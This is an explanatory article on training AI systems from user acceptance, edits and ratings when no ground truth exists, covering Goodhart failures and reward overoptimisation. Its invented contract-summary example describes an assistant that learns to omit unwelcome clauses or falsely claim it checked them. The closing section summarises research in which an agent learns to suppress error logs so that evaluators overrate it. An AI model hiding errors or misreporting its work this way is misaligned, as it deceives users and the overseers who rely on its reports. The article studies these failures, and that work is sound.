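# Training a model on user acceptance and correction when its output cannot be checked against ground truth

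## What an acceptance signal records, and what it is meant to stand for

Companies that run AI systems often continue training them after release, using users' reactions. For example, a programmer presses a key to insert a suggested line of code, a shopper gives a translated product title four stars, or someone chatting with a language model types "thanks" or "no, that's wrong". These reactions are plentiful and cost little to collect, and for much of what these systems produce there is no recorded right answer to check the output against. An *acceptance signal* is a yes-or-no record of how a user responded to an output. It is a yes if the user accepted, kept, liked or gave thanks for the output, and a no if the user rejected, corrected or ignored it. A *correction* is a user's change to an output, or a message pointing out what was wrong with it. The *target* is whatever the developer wants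 the training to improve, such as the correctness of an answer or the completion of a task.

A user can accept an output that misses the training target, as in this invented example. An assistant summarises contracts for people who have not read them. Under each summary are two buttons, one to file it and one to open it for correction. The company logs which button the reader presses and trains the assistant on the log. The target is a summary that gets the reader's obligations right and leaves out nothing important. The owner of a small firm uploads a 40-page supply agreement that renews itself for two years unless the firm gives notice 90 days before the term ends. The summary omits the renewal clause, but it reads well and includes the prices and delivery dates, and the owner files it, which the company logs as an acceptance.

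That summary was poor, but it looked fine to the owner because the missing clause left no visible gap. She pressed a button, perhaps because she was satisfied and perhaps because she had a meeting, and the log records only the button press. A developer who treats the log as a measure of quality is therefore assuming that good and bad summaries look different to readers and that readers act on the difference.

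A *hidden error* is a fault that the user cannot see when deciding whether to accept the output. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) created such errors for an experiment. One of its methods was to have a model delete a crucial detail from a response and smooth over the surrounding text. In the paper's example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition, so it would delete every account but still looks like an ordinary command.

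The step from opinion to action has a compact formula in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y\* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user takes the trouble to act, and Y is what the log records, such as whether the user copied the text. The user copies the text only if both Y\* and T are 1. If there is no copy, the user may have disliked the response, not taken the trouble to act, or both. Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate Y\* from such logs, which helps account for users who like a response but do not act. It does not help with the renewal clause, because the owner did like her summary.

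### The kinds of signal and what they cost

Users mostly react when reacting gets them something, so the price of a signal affects who sends it and when.

Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke and puts the text where the user wants it, and this convenience makes acceptance hard to interpret. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Programmers may accept a suggestion just to read it with colour highlighting, or accept several lines in a row before judging them together. Rejection can be even less deliberate, because the software logs one when the programmer presses escape or types something else.

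Editing takes work, but it gives the user a usable text, and an edit carries more information than a key press. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats a single edit as a text to imitate, a preference for the user's version over the machine's, and a cost, measured by how many small changes turn one version into the other. Users may fix only some of the problems, so the edited text can be better than the original but still a poor one to imitate. An untouched output counts as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, and the goal is a policy whose outputs users need to edit least, with a penalty for straying from the original model. That goal is sensible for a writing assistant, the paper's main example. Applied to contracts, it would give a perfect score to the summary without the renewal clause, because the user left it unedited.

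Written corrections can give a model information it would not have found alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in answers to 500 difficult queries and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's message about the fault. A small model repaired 42.7% of the faults without the message and 77.9% with it; a larger one went from 86.3% to 95.6%. Where the larger model had fixed the fault only with the message, a stronger model acting as judge preferred the fixed answer just 54.6% of the time, so another model is not an easy substitute for user feedback. But the simulated user, unlike the owner of the small firm, knew exactly where the fault was.

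A thumbs-up or a star rating takes a click or two and doesn't help the user with the task in hand. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined about 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to translated product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings showed no correlation with the users' (−0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). The users may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase. But the experts hardly agreed with one another either, so the rating task itself was partly responsible. Clicks on search results, which shoppers made to find something, were a more useful signal. The researchers scored each clicked title by how many of its words appeared in the shopper's query, and training on that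 score improved the translations.

Asking a model again takes more typing than thanking it, but it gets the user another attempt. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 instances of feedback in 223 conversations with chatbots. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37, pointed out an error in 31 and asked for clarification in 24. Only 9 were positive. The researchers attribute this imbalance to usefulness, since correcting a model may help the user, while thanking it is less practical. Praise is not always a sign of good output either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found users praising a model to coax it into harmful tasks.

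Someone has to decide what a user's silence means. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) sorts users' replies with instructions that count moving on to the next stage as positive, but tell the model to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. Users may also be silent about something they never saw. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) reports a rejection rate that is too high because it counts editors who never opened the machine-written description they were offered as rejecting it.

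### Why the right answer is missing

A *paired label* is a known right answer for a particular output, or a known verdict on it. With enough paired labels, a developer could train on them directly, or at least check the acceptance signal against them. There are three common reasons a developer might not have them.

In the contract example, the user does not see the outcome. The facts are on page 31 of the agreement, and a lawyer could produce a paired label by reading the contract and marking the summary. Doing so for every summary would cost about as much as having the lawyer write them.

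Sometimes the outcome becomes known only much later. The firm discovers the renewal clause when it tries to change supplier, two years after the owner pressed the button, and nobody connects the dispute with the log entry. Late outcomes can also be too few to use. In the Wikipedia trial, editors published 2,125 machine-written descriptions. A later reversal by another editor would have been some evidence against an edit, but the whole experiment produced only 20 reversals of machine-written edits, too few for a statistical comparison.

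Sometimes the target is the user's own intention, which the user is best placed to judge. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typing interface for people who cannot use a keyboard. The user looks at a word on the screen, the interface guesses the word from a webcam image, and the user can reject the guess with a backspace. In a test with 12 participants, the researchers assigned the words, so they knew which guesses were correct. Participants deleted wrong words and kept right ones in 98.6% of interactions.

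*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a paralysed man whose brain implant turned his attempts to speak into text, 183,060 sentences in all. He rated each sentence, under instructions to mark it correct only if it matched what he had tried to say down to the plural endings, and he could correct it on screen. The researchers then retrained the decoder partly on sentences he had confirmed. He too knew what the output should say, so his acceptance starts out as far stronger evidence that the output is right than that of a reader who has never seen the contract.

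Many products mix these situations. The owner of the firm is an excellent judge of whether a summary is too long for her but a poor judge of whether it is complete, and one button press has to cover both. Other users may also not share her preferences. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real user feedback in 2026, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is correcting the answer for himself, and others who ask for one may not want it vegan.

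### How the signal changes the model

The simplest method is fine-tuning on accepted outputs. The developer collects the summaries that readers filed, discards the rest, and trains the model to make each filed summary more probable given its contract. Kreutzer and colleagues used highly rated translations this way and found the method surprisingly hard to beat. The model learns to imitate everything about the accepted outputs, including what they leave out.

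In reinforcement learning, the model is usually called a *policy*, meaning a rule that chooses an output for each input. The policy produces new outputs, each output receives a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The number is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target during training. Users cannot score every output in a long training run, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what feedback an output would get, and use its predictions as the scores. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

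Gao and colleagues' typing interface runs the whole loop in miniature, with a simple rule in place of a separately trained policy. It starts with an ordinary gaze-tracking program and a reward model trained on old logs of kept and deleted words. For each new webcam image x, it picks a word u with probability

π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) × π₀(u | x)

where π₀ is the original program's probability for that word and p is the reward model's estimate that the user will keep it. The user backspaces or carries on, the interface records 0 or 1, and the reward model takes a small training step before the next word.

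The feedback in this loop is *on-policy data*, meaning feedback on outputs from the version of the model being updated. In a test that replayed handwriting samples from 60 people, freezing the reward model after its initial training made little difference at first but reduced accuracy considerably later. An interface learns best from its own mistakes, and old logs may not contain them. For contract summaries, fresh data would keep the reward model up to date on what readers file, but it would still be predicting the button press. If readers prefer shorter summaries and cannot see what is missing, the reward model will give higher scores to summaries that leave things out.

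### Counting good and bad acceptances

Suppose the company pays a lawyer to read 100 contracts and mark their summaries good or bad, then repeats the exercise after a round of training. The figures are invented.

| Version of the assistant | Lawyer's verdict | Summaries | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Good | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Before training | Bad | 20 | 12 | 60% |
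| After training | Good | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| After training | Bad | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The share of good outputs that users accept is the *true-accept rate*, here 90% before training. The share of bad outputs that they accept is the *false-accept rate*, 60%. Subtracting one from the other gives *J*, or Youden's index:

J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

If J is 1, users accept every good output and no bad ones. If it is 0, they accept good and bad outputs at the same rate, so acceptance carries no information about quality. At 0.30, the readers' verdicts are noisy, but they accept good outputs more often than bad ones, which is enough to train on under some conditions.

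J is different from the rate at which users are right, so the 98.6% agreement in the typing study is not enough to calculate it. If one word in ten had been wrong, and every user error had been to leave a wrong word in place, the false-accept rate would have been 14% and J would have been 0.86. That is the lowest J possible with one word in ten wrong, and it is still far better than the contract readers' J.

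After training, users accept 93 summaries in 100, up from 84, but the number of good summaries has fallen from 80 to 60 and J has dropped to 0.05. Without the lawyer, the company would see only the rise in acceptance and might well think the training had worked. Perhaps the assistant has learned to skip awkward clauses, which makes its summaries more pleasant to read. The result is a *Goodhart failure*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a proxy that tracked the target stops doing so because someone is optimising the proxy. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the target. For example, an assistant would be reward hacking if it ended every summary by claiming to have checked all the clauses when it hadn't.

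Real systems have shown milder versions. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbot responses generated using several user signals as guides. Annotators preferred the responses from several of these signals to the baseline. But using whether the user replied as the signal produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people tend to reply when provoked. A signal that combined joy with the length of the user's reply cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

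## Theory: when a noisy yes or no still teaches the right thing

Users can make many mistakes and still give a useful training signal, as long as they accept good outputs more often than bad ones. Suppose that a share q of a model's outputs is good, and that users accept good outputs at a true-accept rate a and bad ones at a false-accept rate f. The share of all outputs that they accept is then

acceptance = aq + f(1 − q) = f + (a − f)q = f + Jq

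If both rates stay fixed, acceptance can change only through q, the share of good outputs. When J is positive, acceptance rises exactly when q rises. When J is 0, acceptance stays at f regardless of q, and when J is negative, acceptance rises as q falls.

If the true-accept rate is 0.8 and the false-accept rate is 0.3, J is 0.5. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 then lifts acceptance from 0.55 to 0.65. Users still accept three in ten bad outputs, and nobody can tell which ones, but the rise in acceptance reflects better output. A smaller J makes the same improvement harder to detect. With J at 0.05, acceptance would rise by only one percentage point.

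All of this depends on the error rates staying constant. Training can change them, as it did for the contract assistant, whose false-accept rate rose from 60% to 90%.

### How J sets the direction of training

The formula compares two states of a model but does not describe how training moves the model from one to the other. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Rate or Fate?* for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. They had automatic checkers in mind, such as tests that run a program and check its output. But a checker that passes some bad programs and fails some good ones has a true-accept rate and a false-accept rate, just as users do.

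In GRPO, the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt and the checker scores each one 0 or 1. The method subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the outputs with positive results more probable. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad output to a particular prompt. After the rescaling, good outputs score higher than bad ones by J/σ(p) on average, where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the raw scores. In the simplest version of the model, with one good and one bad way of answering, this gives

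rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps. Apart from J, every factor is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is 0, there is no systematic push and p only drifts. If J is below 0, p climbs towards 1, and further training makes the model worse. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes the rate of learning but not its fate, which is where the paper's title comes from. By the researchers' estimate, training at a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

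The result assumes small training steps and on-policy data, with a fresh group of outputs at each step. It also treats each prompt as a separate choice among a few ways of answering. The model must produce a good output at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model keeps p from reaching 0 or 1. If J is positive, p settles between 0 and its original value, and if J is negative, between its original value and 1. The penalty can limit the damage from a misleading signal, but it can't make the signal useful.

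Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the checker's verdicts to produce different values of J. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |
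| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory, and the collapse at −0.1 is severe for such a small negative value. The claim about where training ends up has less support, because the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The researchers leave open where those runs would have finished.

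The formula can also explain why the two rows with a J of 0.3 differ. When a model is wrong about seven times in eight, a lenient checker that accepts 70% of bad programs produces scores that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality. The strict checker's scores vary much less, so its J/σ(p) is more than twice as large. The strict checker loses this advantage to the lenient one once more than half of the outputs are good. Users who accept almost anything resemble the lenient checker, so they would probably teach a weak model slowly even if their J is positive.

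### Errors that repeat

Random flips do less harm than repeated errors, because they tend to average out and don't consistently reward any particular bug. But tests and users often make the same mistake every time. A test suite that never tries an empty list will always pass a program that fails only on empty lists, and one reader after another might overlook the same missing clause.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment on such errors, with the main questions and criteria fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy earned its reward by passing each task's roughly three original tests, which are "leaky" because they let some wrong programs through. The other had to pass about a hundred extra tests instead.

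The leak did little harm on average. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the copy trained on the leaky tests ended 0.20 percentage points below the other. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance, and both copies had improved on the original model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. It did not grow in two other small models either, or when Zhang trained those for 800 steps instead of 400, although a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in one model's longer runs. Zhang relates this to the theory of Rad and colleagues, reasoning that a weak test suite that still separates right from wrong on average has a J well above 0, so wrong programs should not become more common.

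However, the copy trained on the leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, with no matching gain in ability. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. The extra tests had wrongly rejected some of them, but 47.57% contained real bugs. The interval around that figure is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) because the failures cluster on certain tasks. The audit was exploratory rather than preregistered, and the figure was 68.84% before Zhang applied stricter rules for calling a program wrong.

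Before training, Zhang could predict where the leak would occur by drawing 16 programs per task from the original model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks where this check found a leak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the clean tasks. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so training made only those programs more likely.

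The original model was already making the same mistakes, which suggests that training selected existing errors rather than creating new ones. That is reassuring for small models trained for a few hundred steps, but it provides little evidence about a larger model trained for longer, which might learn errors that the original model rarely made.

### How an average J above 0 can mislead

When a correct program and a buggy one both pass every time, J for that pair is 0, and the reward cannot distinguish them. User feedback can be worse than uninformative, because users may actively dislike a correct output. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of the contracts in the summary example are ordinary and 20% contain a clause that readers would rather not hear about. For the second kind, a good summary upsets the reader, while a bad one reads smoothly.

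| Kind of contract | Share of contracts | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | J | Good summaries before training | Good summaries after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| Unwelcome clause | 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 50% | 10% |

A lawyer who checked a random sample before training, without separating the two kinds of contract, would find a true-accept rate of 0.86 and a false-accept rate of 0.68. J would be about 0.19, which looks safe, but the model can learn to behave differently on each kind because its input shows which kind it has. Training improves summaries of ordinary contracts only a little, because there was little left to gain, and makes summaries of the others much worse. Across all contracts, acceptance rises from 83% to 87% and the share of good summaries falls from 82% to 78%.

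The mix of good and bad outputs in each group changed, while readers' two accept rates for each kind of contract stayed fixed. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* applies to one prompt at a time, so a positive J across all prompts does not guarantee that training moves the model in the right direction on each prompt, or on each kind of prompt. The relevant J is the one for each kind of case that the model can tell apart, and an overall J can hide the cases where users are most easily misled.

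### Why silence is not a no

So far, every output has received a yes or a no. In many products the log contains only a yes, such as a copied response, and a silence. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, Y = Y\* × T, a copy takes both liking (Y\*) and acting (T). Suppose users like 60% of responses and are inclined to copy what they like 30% of the time, independently of whether they like a particular response. Out of 100 responses, the users fall into four groups:

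- 18 like the response and copy it.
- 42 like it but do not bother to copy it.
- 12 dislike it, and would have copied it if they had liked it.
- 28 dislike it and would not have copied it anyway.

The log shows 18 copies and 82 silences, and just over half of the silences come from satisfied users. Counting every silence as a rejection would train the reward model to treat most of the responses users liked as bad.

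The error would not change the ranking of responses if users were equally likely to copy any response they liked. But people copy facts into documents and seldom copy small talk. If users like 50% of factual answers and copy 60% of those they like, the copy rate is 30%. If they like 90% of conversational replies and copy 20% of those, the copy rate is 18%. In this example, a reward model trained on copies would favour the factual style, even though users like it less.

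Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, is designed to undo this. It trains one estimator for the probability that a user likes a response and another for the probability that the user is inclined to act. From these it calculates how likely each silence is to belong to each of the three silent groups. A silence with a 51% chance of coming from a satisfied user counts as 51% of a yes and 49% of a no when the method updates the liking estimator. The researchers prove that the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they knew every user's real preference. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones.

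The log alone cannot guarantee that condition. A copy rate of 18% could mean that users like 60% of responses and copy 30% of the ones they like, but it fits equally well if they like 30% and copy 60% of those, or like 90% and copy 20%. More data would make the 18% more precise without showing how to split it into the two rates. The two estimators are also interchangeable in the method's formulas, so swapping their values everywhere would fit the log just as well.

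Answering this question requires information from outside the log. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the response, or find something that affects copying but not liking, such as a copy button hidden on some screens. A model's existing knowledge might also help. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, both estimators build on an existing reward model, so they do not start from the log alone.

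The experiments were encouraging, but they used simulated feedback. The researchers took three datasets of responses rated by people or models, converted the ratings to likes and dislikes, and randomly chose which likes the log would show. On one dataset, ImplicitRM's predictions explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, against 15% for a method that counted silence as a no. On the hardest dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%, and the best competing method reached 28%. Because the simulated users followed Y = Y\* × T exactly, none of them copied a response they disliked, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users misclick.

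### Learning which reactions mean yes

A developer may not know which reactions signal approval. One person may sigh in relief because a device got something right, and another in annoyance because it got something wrong. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* whether a system could learn what such reactions mean and how to act well at the same time, without ever being told that an action was right.

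Their system sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a reaction. It also learns a decoder, which turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. Let q be the share of right actions under the policy being trained, and q₀ the share when the system acts at random. Then

difference in average decoded score = Δ × (q − q₀)

where Δ is the average score of reactions to right actions minus the average score of reactions to wrong ones. This is the acceptance formula applied to two policies and subtracted, with Δ in the place of J. The system looks for the policy and decoder that make the difference as large as possible.

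The product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when a decoder that reads every reaction backwards is combined with a policy that is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore require random actions to be bad enough. If the task is to name a handwritten digit, random guesses are right 10% of the time. The product can then reach at most 0.1 for the backwards solution, since no policy is right less than 0% of the time, but 0.9 for the correct one. With only two equally likely answers, both solutions could reach 0.5, and the method could not tell them apart.

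The researchers tested the method on the digit task. The system saw a picture of a handwritten 1 after a right guess and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one, but was not told what either meant. It reached 82.21% accuracy, compared with 85.58% for a system that received the actual reward for each guess and 90.62% for one trained on the right answers.

Sorting the reactions into clusters would have been enough in that test, but Xie and colleagues prove that it isn't enough in general. They describe ten versions of the task, each with a different digit that means "right" and nine that mean "wrong". If the system guesses at random, all ten versions produce the same mix of pictures, so the pictures alone don't reveal which digit means "right". The system has to learn how the reactions depend on what it does.

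The method's main condition is that, given whether the action was right, the user's reaction does not depend on the situation or the particular action. Xie and colleagues consider this independence reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing approval, but not for raw brain signals, which they would first process to remove other influences. Readers of contract summaries clearly violate it if "right" means a correct summary. They would correct a summary full of gibberish, but if a summary read smoothly and omitted a clause, they would file it as they would a correct one because the error is hidden.

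Later work relaxes the condition but does not remove it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well as on whether it was right, but still not on the situation. This does not cover the contract example, because a reader's reaction to a wrong summary may depend on what she already knows about the contract. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) allows reactions to differ between users, but assumes that a user with a given attitude to an item reacts the same way whatever the item is. It also allows for more than two attitudes, so that an indifferent user can be distinguished from a dissatisfied one. This method recovers the user's attitude, which is useful for recommending films but is no evidence of whether a legal summary is complete.

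### What a correction adds

A correction contains more than a yes or no, but a developer still has to decide what to learn from it. Misra and colleagues analyse the three readings of an edit introduced earlier: a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the original, and a cost equal to the size of the edit. Their theory relies on a "balance equation" for users' behaviour:

chance of editing y into y′ / chance of editing y′ into y = π\*(y′) / π\*(y)

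Here π\* is the ideal policy for the given request. If it gives y′ three times the probability of y, users must be three times as likely to turn y into y′ as to do the reverse. Another assumption is that users have a minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible text in one edit.

Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for imitation, but it includes an error term that more data does not remove. The term grows with the distance between the original model and the ideal policy, and shrinks as γ rises. This makes sense because a model that imitates incomplete edits learns to write text that still needs editing.

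Treating an edit as a preference avoids that problem, because the edit can show which direction is better even if the result is far from the best text. The error can therefore shrink towards zero however small γ is. But the data must cover the differences between possible policies well enough to compare them.

Learning from how much users edit each output can also reach the ideal policy, and the proof does not need the balance equation. This method works best if the original model already gives reasonable probability to good outputs and if the amount of editing depends on the text in a simple way.

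To test these trade-offs, the researchers had a language model play the user in two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. A thorough editor revised each draft to meet all of the editor's hidden preferences, while a partial editor acted on only some of them. After training on one editor's revisions, each model wrote 200 texts for the thorough editor. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

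| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor's data | Summaries, partial editor's data | Emails, thorough editor's data | Emails, partial editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation did worse when the edits were partial, especially for summaries, which fits the theory. Learning from preferences did better with partial edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it left the model worse than it was before training. Combining the two worked very well for summaries and less consistently for emails. The researchers did not run the cost method because it was hard to implement, so the comparison with it remains theoretical. The simulated editors also provide no evidence about hidden errors, because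 they knew the preferences that the drafts were supposed to meet.

A system that learns from written corrections must also decide how widely to apply them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and classifies each part by its relation to the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer must satisfy it, as with a factual correction, and a "Spec" if only some valid answers would, as with a request for an analogy from the kitchen. It is "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, as with an unrelated request for a poem. The system trains its default behaviour only on the Fixes, and a separate component learns when to apply a Spec. The language model itself does the sorting, so a mistake about what the task requires can still become part of the default behaviour.

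None of these methods justifies treating an uncorrected passage as correct. Misra and colleagues' proofs are about reaching a policy whose outputs need little editing, not one whose outputs are true. The three readings handle an untouched summary differently. Under imitation, the model learns to reproduce the summary, including its missing clause. Under the cost reading, the summary gets a perfect score. As a preference pair, it has no effect because the two texts are identical. Li and colleagues' method also discourages changes that the Fixes do not call for, which protects good passages from needless rewriting but tends to leave unnoticed errors in place.

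## Theory: why optimising the signal can break its link to the target

Acceptance is a safe guide when J is positive and users' error rates stay fixed. Training can change those rates even if the users stay the same, because it changes which mistakes they see.

Suppose, with invented figures, that readers accept 90% of good contract summaries, 20% of bad ones with visible errors, and 95% of bad ones with hidden errors, perhaps because a summary that leaves out awkward clauses is more pleasant to read. The assistant can write in a careful style, with figures and page numbers that let readers notice when something doesn't fit, or in a polished style, with smooth prose and nothing to check.

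| Style | Good summaries | Errors | Share accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | Visible | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 69% | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Polished | 50% | Hidden | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 92.5% | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

Training on acceptance favours the polished style, even though that style is wrong more often. Nearly all of its advantage comes from hiding errors. If the careful style kept its 70% accuracy but hid its errors, acceptance would rise from 69% to 91.5%. The polished style's additional errors add only one more percentage point.

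Even if the polished style's J were slightly positive, it would be accepted more often than the careful style. If readers accepted 85% of hidden errors instead of 95%, J would be 0.05 and the polished style would still get 87.5% acceptance. The careful style is accepted more often only if readers accept fewer than 48% of hidden errors. If the assistant started out using each style half the time, the average J would be about 0.23, which can again hide the danger.

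### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can destroy the link between a proxy and a goal. Several can operate at once.

In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a company tries 50 versions of its assistant for a week each and keeps the one with the highest acceptance. The winner is probably both better than average and lucky that week. If quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the differences between versions, then when a version scores six points above average, about three of those points come from quality. A developer who knows this can discount the score, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat. In this simple case a higher score still means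 better quality on average, so noise alone makes the gains from optimisation smaller than the scores suggest, but does not make optimisation harmful.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation moves the system outside the range where the proxy worked. Suppose most summaries run from 300 to 600 words, and in that range readers prefer the shorter ones, which are also better written. A reward model trained on their reactions may learn that shorter is better and push the assistant towards 60 words, which leaves no room for the renewal clause. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, or the relationship between proxy and target may be different in the new range. The polished style is an example of the second case, because acceptance stops tracking quality when errors are hidden.

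*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the goal. Normally, a correct summary gives the reader nothing to query, so the reader files it. If the developer removes the page references, readers have less to query, whether or not the summary is correct. The crudest intervention is to set the proxy directly, for example with software that files a summary automatically after ten seconds.

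In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone with different goals manipulates the signal. A supplier that sends the same contract to thousands of small firms could open accounts with the summary service, upload the contract and file only the summaries that omit the renewal clause. Similarly, if a company pays its own product team according to acceptance, the team may find ways to raise acceptance without improving the summaries.

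### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a proxy before quality suffers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two responses the gold model would score higher. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

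They measured drift from the original model with *KL divergence*, which is 0 if two policies give every output the same probability and grows as the policies move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation erodes them. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. Under the best-of-n formula, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gains disappear. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

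More feedback data and larger reward models gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Penalising KL divergence did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The experiments used GPT-3 models and separate reward models, but the same rise and fall occurs without either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found this pattern in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

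These curves cover only part of the problem with acceptance signals, because they show the effect of predicting feedback imperfectly in an experiment where the feedback was correct by definition. Fresh feedback can reduce prediction errors. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. But a reward model that predicted readers' clicks perfectly would still score the polished style higher, because readers prefer it.

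### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices between outputs supply the reward. In the model, the evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses whichever option seems more valuable given that belief, with some randomness. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and the developer collects unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise apparent value instead of true value.

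When apparent value exceeds true value, the difference is an overestimation error. When it falls short, the difference is an underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If one policy maximises apparent value but not true value, and another maximises true value but not apparent value, the first has higher apparent value and lower true value than the second. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They use *overjustification* for reducing underestimation in a way that lowers true value.

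In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects that the agent either hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will judge a log that doesn't mention CUDA more favourably than one that shows an error. The agent therefore learns to suppress errors, which gets it credit for successful installations and avoids most of the blame for failures.

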